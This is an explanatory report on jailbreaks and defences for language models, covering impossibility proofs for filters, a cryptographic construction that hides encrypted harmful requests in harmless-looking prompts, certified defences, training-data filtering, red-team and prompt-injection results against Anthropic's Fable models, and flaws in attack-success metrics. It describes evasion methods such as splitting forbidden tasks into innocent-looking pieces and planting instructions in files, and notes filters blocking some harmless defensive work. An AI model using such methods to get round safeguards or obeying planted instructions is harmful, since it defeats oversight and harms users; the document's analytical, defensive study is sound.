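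The claim that prompts can bring out any behaviour with a positive probability needs the assumption about *β*. If a model ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence once in a million times, no prompt can make that sentence more likely. Real models do respond to prompts, but nobody has shown that their good and bad behaviour always separates into two components that stay distinguishable. If the difference between the components fades as the text gets longer, the attacker may need a much longer prompt, or the proof may fail. The proof also requires the ill-behaved component to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt.

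Real products also differ from the model in the theorem because they limit prompt length and have filters and account bans. An attacker cannot sample from the true *P*₋, although the Llama experiment suggests that an imitation can be good enough. The theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, not that a long set of instructions will be complete or correct.

### Why no filter works for every model

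Putting a filter in front of a model cannot avoid the problem for every model if the filter runs significantly faster than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves this, assuming that a standard kind of cryptography is secure.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to create. In the version used here, the solver has to square a number repeatedly, each time dividing by a large number *n* and keeping the remainder. No known method speeds this up by using many processors at once. The puzzle's creator knows the two prime factors of *n* and can use them to find the answer quickly.

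Ball and colleagues then construct an attacker and a model that fit together:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, with the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A simple text generator normally makes random choices as it writes harmless prompts. The attacker uses these digits in place of the random choices, and the result reads like any other harmless prompt.
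3. The model works backwards from the text to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell these prompts from harmless ones. It could block them only by blocking the harmless ones too.

They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, and this one holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But for this proof they construct the definition of harm as well as the model, so that an answer counts as harmful because of a message hidden in it.

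The result is an existence proof, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived, since no developer would deliberately train a chatbot to decode such messages. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, citing a 2016 attack that stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The result is a good reason not to promise that a filter will work with every model, but it is little evidence of how often a particular filter fails with a particular model.

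The theorem about prompts also does not rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model, or one that reads the model's internal activity. Ball and colleagues object that an equally powerful filter would itself need to be made safe, and that a developer who had one could use it in place of the untrusted model. A developer can also train the model itself to refuse.

### What a certified defence guarantees

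Safety can be proved for narrow classes of attack. The easiest proof to follow is the one for erase-and-check, a defence that Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. It guards against attacks that add tokens to a harmful request, as the automated attacks of 2023 did.

Suppose an attacker may add up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. Erase-and-check runs an ordinary safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. One of them must be the original request, so if the filter flags that request on its own, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can get it through.

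The guarantee makes the worst case as easy to measure as an average, because testers only have to run the filter on harmful requests without any attacks added. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 such requests, and a small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 in its test. Those are also the certified detection rates when any permitted suffix is added, including untested ones.

The defence requires extra computation, and the amount depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 20-token prompt and up to six added tokens, it has to check six shortened versions if the additions come at the end, 105 if they form one block anywhere, and about 60,000 if they can be scattered through the prompt. In Kumar and colleagues' tests of the scattered case, the small classifier needed 28 seconds per prompt. Each version checked also adds a chance of blocking a harmless prompt by mistake.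 With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 filter let 97% of harmless prompts through, but its accuracy fell faster when the additions could come anywhere.

The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it or spreads it over several messages, because then no shortened version of the prompt matches the original request. It also covers only requests that the filter recognises in plain form.

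### Certificates from random masking

Other certificates come from randomised smoothing, a method that researchers first developed for image classifiers. The defence makes many copies of a prompt, hides random tokens in each and lets a detector vote on whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose it hides each token with probability *m*, and the attacker has replaced *d* tokens. With probability *mᵈ* a copy hides all the replaced tokens, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. If *v* is the share of votes for "harmful" without the attack, Chen and colleagues show that the share under attack is at least

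$$v-(1-m^d)$$

If the detector labels 99% of the copies "harmful" and the result is the majority label, hiding 90% of the tokens protects against six replacements, while hiding half does not protect against even one. A strong guarantee therefore requires a detector that can recognise a harmful request from a few scattered words.

Chen and colleagues used a related method, which replaces tokens at random, to certify a detector based on GPT-4o against 2.02 token changes on average. They certified a detector based on Llama-3-8B against 6.41 when the attacker could only change a reserved area at the end of the prompt. Their earlier attack used 20 tokens and failed against most of the random defences, so neither the attack nor the proof shows whether such a defence holds against attacks between the certified length and 20 tokens.

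Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, train the model to understand partly hidden prompts. On Llama-3, this cut the success rate of gradient attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. But these figures are test results, and the stated condition for the certificate seems too lenient. If half of the copies contain a changed token, the condition would certify a prompt with 51% of the votes, even though an attacker who influences half of the votes could overturn that majority.

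Some certificates depend on assumptions about the attacks. The certificate for SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that changes random characters in a prompt, was based on the assumption that a jailbreak stops working completely once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that the success rate declines gradually, and replaces the old certificate with a probabilistic one.

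Long conversations weaken the guarantees further. If a model is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of staying safe in each turn, the guarantee for the whole conversation falls to 60% after 10 turns and 8% after 50. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, slow this decline by assuming that a conversation safely away from harm tends to stay there. In one of their worked examples, the guarantee after 20 turns rises from 12% to 24%. They estimate how well the assumption holds by sampling, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates. It also covers only small edits, such as five changed characters per message, and not an attacker who gradually steers the conversation towards a harmful subject.

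### Removing the knowledge

A different approach is to make sure the model has nothing dangerous to reveal. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt can bring out an ill-behaved component, but the component can use only what the model has learned or what the prompt contains.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing biology texts related to biological weapons from the training data. They made a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Any training document with at least two of the terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data.

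They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data. To avoid working with dangerous material, they tested the models on related but fairly harmless knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The attackers in this experiment had the model's weights and could train it further. They can usually undo earlier safeguards this way within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later defeated with prompts alone.

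O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can run it can probably run a longer one. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous equivalent might be harder to produce.

The filtered models still answered questions about dangerous topics well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage. An AI agent that can search the web may therefore find what its training left out, although a person with the same search engine could find it too.

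Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, but not to write an insult or to try to comply with a harmful request.

Even for knowledge, the limit on the worst case has been found by experiment, not proved. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might recover more knowledge. A more capable model might also infer some of the missing facts from its remaining knowledge, and a test on small models cannot rule this out.

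The method makes a model safer by making it less capable, so it withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from attackers. A company that keeps its model's weights private could restore some of that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model consult a database of the sensitive material only when it is working for users the company trusts.

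## How do the attacker's access, target and goal set the score?

A company can give trusted users help it withholds from the public by running one model with two levels of protection. Anthropic offers its strongest model this way, as Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

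An attack that only the extra safeguards can stop will therefore fail on Fable and succeed on Mythos. A claim about the model's robustness means little unless testers say which version they attacked, what access they had and what they were trying to achieve.

### The model and the system around it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shows how much the safeguards matter. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control) for part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Fable's filters flagged tasks from every one of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability. On most of its products, Anthropic passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a user who asks Fable for an exploit gets roughly what Opus 4.8 would give. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, did not get a working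 exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in about 74 hours of attacking its safeguards.

Even a mild safeguard can change which model looks safer. Anthropic sent its models plainly worded harmful requests, first with no standing instructions and then with those its chat product adds to each conversation. Neither test included the filters.

| Model | Harmful replies, no instructions | Harmful replies, chat product's instructions |
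|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% |

Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 as a bare model, but less safe in the product that the public uses. The grading was strict, and many of Fable's flagged replies discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. These are not attack success rates, because nobody was trying to trick the models, but testers who attack a model also have to choose between targeting the bare model and the product.

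### Filters and what they cost

Fable's filters follow a design that Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. A language model writes example conversations from the rules, and the developers train a filter on them. Anthropic wanted the design to stop universal jailbreaks, and people spent thousands of hours trying to find one.

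*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor meant to be efficient enough for everyday use. The new system has "exchange classifiers", which judge a reply together with the conversation that led to it, and probes, small programs that read the model's internal activity. Anthropic's testers attacked it, as did people recruited through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, the British and American government institutes, and the research organisation FAR.AI.

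Fable 5.1's filter for hacking works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to hacking to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. This saves computation. If the second stage took a quarter as much computation as writing the reply, running it on all traffic would add 25%, but running it on 4% of traffic would add only 1%, plus the small amount the probe uses. But if an attacker gets past the probe, the second stage doesn't check their traffic.

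SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports results for Fable 5, the first of the line. Anthropic's automated attacker had 400 turns per task and could go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The models differ, so the filters may not explain the whole gap. Anthropic described the tasks as mostly simple and had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its production system on more realistic ones.

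The filters also stop some harmless work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks defensive programming less often than Fable 5 did but more often than Opus 5 does, because the company wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. A count of refusals understates the effect on harmless work because it leaves out requests that a weaker model answers in Fable's place. In one benchmark of prompt injection, Opus 4.8 took over in about half of Fable 5.1's programming runs, although the planted attacks may have triggered the filter in some of them.

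### From a chat window to the weights

In a chat product, the company writes the standing instructions, runs the filters and can ban the user. Through a developer interface, customers write their own instructions, send requests automatically and choose some of the settings, such as whether the model reasons before it answers. When Anthropic tested prompt injection against Opus 5 as it operated a computer's screen, 0.18% of attempts succeeded with reasoning on and 3.57% with it off. Customers cannot turn reasoning off for Fable 5.1.

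Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. An attacker could submit examples that weaken its refusals. But the company still runs the model, so it can inspect the examples and filter the replies.

An attacker who has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it without filters, monitoring or bans, and can train it to stop refusing. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), head of the team that attacks models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported far less progress in protecting open-weight models than closed ones. The summary published with the talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise, but Davies did not give that figure in the talk. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute also considers open-weight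 models particularly hard to protect against misuse. Only the safeguards inside the weights remain, which is why O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

Vetting customers is also a safeguard, but a test that starts after the attacker has an account will not measure it. Someone who got access to Mythos under false pretences would face fewer filters than a Fable user. How well Mythos withstands misuse therefore depends partly on how carefully Anthropic checks applicants.

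### Which harm, and whose model

Davies's team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. A score that recorded only success would be 100% for all of them, so Davies compares systems by how long the team took to find one.

The time needed to break a model depends heavily on the kind of harm the attacker wants. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in safeguards against a narrow set of requests. A company can therefore accurately report strong results while people online post toxic replies from the same model, because the two are testing for different harms. An average over all kinds of harm would mostly reflect how many biology questions the testers had included.

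The latest models also differ between companies, with some taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. General ability explains little of this difference. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were only slightly harder to break. GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

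The best safeguards have improved quickly. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold rise in the expert effort needed to break safeguards against biological misuse, from ten minutes to more than seven hours, between two models released six months apart. The comparison is rough because the ten-minute attack was already public. If a longer search produces a universal jailbreak and the attacker publishes it, the next person may again need only ten minutes.

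Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the team's skill, which has grown along with the defences. Today's team might well break a 2024 model's safeguards faster than the team did in 2024, so times recorded in different years probably understate how much the safeguards have improved. Time is also a poor guide to how useful the replies would be. AISI cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

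The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the 2025 times for biology, but the figures cannot show a trend because they cover different domains. According to AISI, the automated search in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

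### A malicious user or a malicious stranger

A system can resist attacks from its own users and still follow a third party's instructions. Gray Swan attacked Fable 5.1 from both positions with an automated attacker called Shade. Acting as a user, Shade asked for information on 100 harmful subjects and 100 "dual-use" ones, which have both harmful and legitimate applications. Anthropic reports that Shade got useful answers on two of the dual-use subjects and none of the harmful ones.

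Shade acted as a third party, planting instructions in material that the model read while programming. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. A strengthened version of Shade succeeded in 56.9% of all attempts, and at least once in 38 of the scenarios. When Anthropic added probes to detect planted instructions, the success rate fell to 12.8%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

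These two tests are not directly comparable, because Gray Swan had trained the strengthened attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, where an outsider does not know the target system and risks detection with repeated attempts. There is still good reason to expect a difference, because a request for help with a weapon is recognisable by its subject, while a planted instruction may ask for something as ordinary as forwarding an email and is harmful only because the user did not want it.

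The safeguards against malicious users seem to have made Fable 5.1 more vulnerable to attacks by strangers. In the strengthened test, the hacking filter sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself led to a successful attack, which implies a success rate of almost 90% on the requests that Opus handled. The filter chose which requests went to Opus, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the requests rather than the models. In a benchmark of fixed attacks, the two models were about equally robust.

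The score also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts when Fable 5.1 was operating a computer's screen. In a separate test of web browsing, professional attackers' planted instructions succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts against the model without its additional safeguards, and in none once Anthropic turned on its strongest set. The 29 successes came in a configuration that users of the product can't choose, because some safeguards are always on, but they still help show what the model itself contributes.

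### One answer or a whole project

An attacker needs only one bad reply to get an embarrassing screenshot, but may need correct answers to dozens of questions to make a weapon. This is why Davies's team looks for universal jailbreaks.

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 questions to complete a project, and a jailbreak works on each question with a probability of 80%. If the attacker asks each question once, the chance of getting all 20 answers is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. With five independent tries at each question, it rises to 99%. But if the jailbreak always works on 16 of the questions and never on the other four, the attacker cannot complete the project, however many times they try. The average success rate per question is 80% in both cases, so testers cannot tell from it whether the attacker would finish.

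Testers also have to decide how good an answer must be for an attack to count as successful. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers gave an automated judge a list of topics that a useful answer would cover and a minimum number that the reply had to address. Raising that minimum can lower the attack success rate without any change to the model.

In Trajectory Labs' work on Fable 5.1, the number of successful attacks depends on what counts as success. The company reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic dismissed one because the model had found and repaired a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that looked defensive or educational. Six of these produced no working exploit, and four produced one only after a weaker model had supplied the crucial steps. The number of successes is ten if evading the purpose of the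 rules is enough, four if the attacker needs a working exploit and may use several models, and zero if Fable has to produce the exploit alone. Anthropic prefers the last reading and expects that weaker models could do about as well on their own, but a real attacker would have no reason to use only one model.

A change in policy can change what counts as a successful attack. Fable 5.1's policy allows anyone to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often a step towards an attack. Fable 5's policy was stricter about source code, so the same reply could count as a successful attack on Fable 5 and as permitted help from Fable 5.1.

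Assessments of Fable 5's robustness have varied widely. SC Media reports that participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular tasks. Soon after the launch in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak. The US government then imposed export controls in response to a jailbreak technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but the figure doesn't cover other techniques.

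In September, Anthropic still knew of no jailbreak for Fable 5 that was "critical", the top rating on its scale. Anthropic rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what attackers can already do, how many tasks they work on, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. A jailbreak can evidently be serious enough to lead to export controls without being rated critical.

The table shows some of these results side by side. The attacker, the measure and the number of attempts differ between rows, and in the row on position they also differ between the two columns.

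| Choice | More favourable to the attacker | Less favourable to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Open weights: about 15 times easier to break | Closed system |
| Settings (Opus 5, operating a screen) | Reasoning off: 3.57% of attempts | Reasoning on: 0.18% |
| Standing instructions (Fable 5.1) | None: 5.3% harmful replies | Chat product's: 0.5% |
| Probes for planted instructions (Fable 5.1, programming) | Off: 56.9% of attempts | On: 12.8% |
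| Attacker's position (Fable 5.1) | Third party: 38 of 40 scenarios | User: 2 of 200 questions |
| Harm domain (one model) | Other harms: 10 minutes | Biological misuse: 5 hours |
| Provider | Least protected: 30 minutes | Best protected: 5 hours |
| Goal (Fable 5 bug bounty) | A particular task: 2 jailbreaks | Universal jailbreak: none |

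## Why can published attack success rates rarely be compared?

Comparisons of attack success rates are often flawed because the rates were measured under different conditions. A new jailbreak that succeeds on 65% of harmful requests may be no better than an older one that succeeds on 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that no journal would accept, in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the usual treatment survive for three.

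### What the score is supposed to estimate

An attack success rate can be judged as an estimate only if testers specify what it estimates, so Chouldechova and colleagues ask them to define this quantity, the estimand, through a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts. The success criterion defines exactly which replies count as harmful for a given request. The goal distribution is the range of harmful requests that matter, with a weight for each. The conditions are everything else about the attack, such as the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the model's settings. The estimand is the probability that an attack under those conditions succeeds, by that criterion, on a request drawn at random from that distribution.

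Two scores can be meaningfully compared if their estimands are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call "conceptual coherence", and if each score measures its estimand accurately, which they call "measurement validity". The drug trial lacks conceptual coherence. Following more patients would reduce the effect of luck, but the trial would still compare two years with three.

A precise definition is not enough either. If testers counted any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful, a judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the score would not measure safety.

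### One reply against the best of 392

The main example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* is Generation Exploitation, an attack described by Huang and colleagues. It keeps the wording of a harmful request and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, it succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG, the automated search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023.

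Huang and colleagues collected eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, they ran the search for 500 steps and collected a single reply to the final prompt. Even a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. The two scores therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them does not show which attack is better. A fairer test would have given GCG the best of 392 prompts taken from different points in its search.

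Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the settings mattered by collecting 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed at around 20% except at the most random settings, but with the best of 49 it rose as the settings became more random.

The reason is again how the chance of success is spread across requests. Extra randomness made some requests less likely to work, but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. As with models A and B, a small chance on many requests leads to more successful requests over many attempts than a large chance on a few.

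Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts at each request but gave the undisguised requests only one. They sent each undisguised request 50 times to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with highly random sampling, and 83% of the requests worked at least once. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak and counts the best of many attempts should show that it works better than sending the undisguised request the same number of times. The shared limit on calls to the target model in He and colleagues' study allows that kind of comparison.

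Other conditions can matter as much as the number of attempts. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, which compares 15 commercial models, separates attacks made in a single message from attacks that continue over a conversation. From single messages to conversations, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by almost 35 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. A single setting can have a similar effect. The rate for conversations with Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 points lower with reasoning turned on.

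### Harmful requests that are harmless

Even when two tests use the same conditions, the requests may not represent the goals testers care about. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories taken from companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, 31% of the requests succeeded on the smaller Llama 2 and 52% on Vicuna. In some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%.

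Either these models were very unsafe or the requests were flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Answering these questions does not violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

The political activities category had the same problem. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and concluded that attacks often got round OpenAI's ban on such activities. But complying would clearly have violated the policy for only one of the ten requests. For two it clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline.

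Chouldechova and colleagues repeated these same 160 requests 50 times, so their 83% presumably also includes some answers to harmless questions. That makes it a poor estimate of how often Llama 2 does harm. The comparison with the jailbreaks is less affected, because Chu and colleagues had tested the jailbreaks on the same requests.

Testers can collect requests from real users instead of inventing them. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, did this for a test of AI agents in December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 conversations. The 15 models tested complied with 18.9% of the fraud requests and 11.6% of the hacking requests. For the same models, a test with nine fraud requests for every hacking request would therefore give an average of about 18%, and one with the opposite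 mix about 12%.

The choice of attacks also makes success rates hard to compare. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmarking group MLCommons, reports that the same tactic can work well on one system and badly on another. An average over tactics can therefore favour a system that resists the tactics the testers included most often.

### How a judge's mistakes change the score

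Judges make two kinds of mistake: they miss harmful replies and they flag harmless ones. Let *r* be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. With one attempt per request, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\times r + \text{FPR}\times(1-r)$$

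Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. The scores still differ, because the judge makes different mistakes on each system. These are the error rates that their example implies, for 100 replies from each:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
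| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

A paper that reported only the judge's overall accuracy would give readers no reason to doubt that X is safer.

False positives matter more as models improve. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A model with a true attack success rate of 1% will then have a measured rate of about 5.9%, and about 85% of the apparent successes will be false positives. A model with a true rate of 2% will have a measured rate of 6.7%. The second model is twice as easy to attack, but its measured rate is only slightly higher, and sampling error could easily hide the difference.

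If testers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}]-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

The correction gives 50% for both X and Y. But testers need the judge's error rates for each model separately, so people must label a sample of every model's replies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this. The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator gets close to zero.

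There is good evidence that judges' errors differ between models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two of their judges, a set of rules and GPT-4, often marked Claude 2.1's safe replies as harmful because of their distinctive style, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Other researchers have found that language models used as judges tend to favour their own output. Mazeika and colleagues, who developed the benchmark HarmBench, found that measured success rates fall as replies get longer. Chouldechova and colleagues think this could be because judges make different mistakes on long replies.

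Judges' errors can also differ between attacks on the same model. GCG and similar searches add strings of near-gibberish to a request, which may confuse the model into producing irrelevant text. Some common judges wrongly count such text as a success, so these attacks may look more successful than they are.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) cite a still more pessimistic result. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn and colleagues, found that language-model judges were on average only slightly better than chance at assessing replies to attacks. If that is typical, many small differences between published scores are meaningless.

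### Answers that are no use to an attacker

A judge may follow its instructions correctly and still count replies that would not help anyone. A model might begin "Sure, here are the steps" and continue with advice so vague that the attacker learns nothing. *StrongREJECT* (2024) drew attention to judges that count such replies as successes. Huang and colleagues found that their judge had even flagged some replies made up entirely of the special markers that models use for unknown words or the end of a text, and they filtered these out.

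Nikolić and colleagues (2025) examined replies that contain an answer and found that attacks lower the quality of those answers. One plausible explanation is that disguising a request from the safeguards also makes it harder for the model to understand. Ranking attacks by success rate can therefore put them in the wrong order. A jailbreak that gets answers to 90% of requests, half of them correct, gives the attacker correct answers to 45% of requests. A jailbreak that gets answers to only 60%, nine-tenths of them correct, gives correct answers to 54%.

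With agents, judges can make the opposite mistake and miss harm that has already happened. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model used a tool before refusing. A judge that read only the final message would count these as clean refusals. Whether they should count as harmful depends on what the tool did, since looking something up is different from sending a fraudulent email.

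A success rate also treats all successes as equal. An answer that contains nothing beyond an encyclopedia article counts as much as one that solves an attacker's hardest problem. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. The proposal is modelled on CVSS, the scale that security experts use to rate software flaws. Anthropic's ratings of jailbreaks for Fable 5 use similar criteria.

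### Does the same jailbreak work twice?

ASR@K counts a request as broken if any of *K* attempts works. Monteuuis and colleagues proposed the opposite rule in May 2026: a jailbreak counts only if the judge returns a "harmful" verdict *k* times in a row. If each verdict is "harmful" with probability *p*, independently of the others, the two scores for that request are

$$1-(1-p)^K \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^k$$

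If a jailbreak has a 50% chance of working on each of ten independent trials, the chance that it works at least once is 99.9%, and the chance that it works every time is 0.1%. Someone who needs one answer cares about the first figure, while someone who wants to sell or reuse the jailbreak cares more about the second.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models, using requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and two versions of Llama Guard as judges. When they required ten verdicts instead of one, the success rates fell by between 12 and 24 percentage points. The rate for the PAIR attack fell from 96% to 80%. They present this as evidence that jailbreaks often fail when repeated.

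Their own results indicate that the whole decline came from the judges instead. A language model used as a judge can also pick its words at random, so it may give different verdicts on the same reply. When the researchers turned that randomness off, the success rates did not fall, however many verdicts they required. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack scored 32% at the most random setting, compared with 86% when the judge was consistent.

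The judge's randomness can have such a large effect because some replies are borderline. Suppose seven of ten replies are clearly harmful and the judge flags each of the other three half the time. With one verdict per reply, the score could be anything from 70% to 100%. Turning off the randomness makes the score repeatable but not necessarily correct, since the judge will make the same mistakes each time.

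The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because Monteuuis and colleagues describe their test set as ten requests in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten requests, a single changed verdict can move the score by ten points. The attacks ranked in the same order however many verdicts the researchers required, so the problem seems to affect absolute scores more than rankings within one study.

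Jailbreaks that work once often fail when repeated. Hughes and colleagues found that their successful prompts produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when sent again. Outside researchers cannot always remove this variation. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each, with the randomness set to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5% of the time.

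### What the leaderboards count

A leaderboard solves part of the problem by testing many models in the same way. But scores from different leaderboards are not comparable, because the organisations that run them have chosen to estimate different quantities.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from public competitions and keeps the test requests private so that developers cannot train on them. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the *AI Security Leaderboard*, looks for universal jailbreaks among combinations of 67 common techniques and converts the results into a dollar cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that the cost assumes an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026 and describes it in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

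| Test | What the score means | Attacks and attempts | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, misuse safeguards | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Single messages and conversations, one attempt | 54 models |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Cost of finding an attack that works on over 75% of requests in a domain | 1,000 random combinations of static techniques, plus 500 guided by experts | Four companies' flagship models |
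| Artificial Analysis, Safety Index | Weighted mean of refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | Test requests, some using common jailbreak techniques | Closed models through their makers' own services; open-weight models without filters |
| 凤凰网, on Arena's agent test | Share of runs in which the agent complies | Real users' requests, five runs each | 15 open-weight models, offline |

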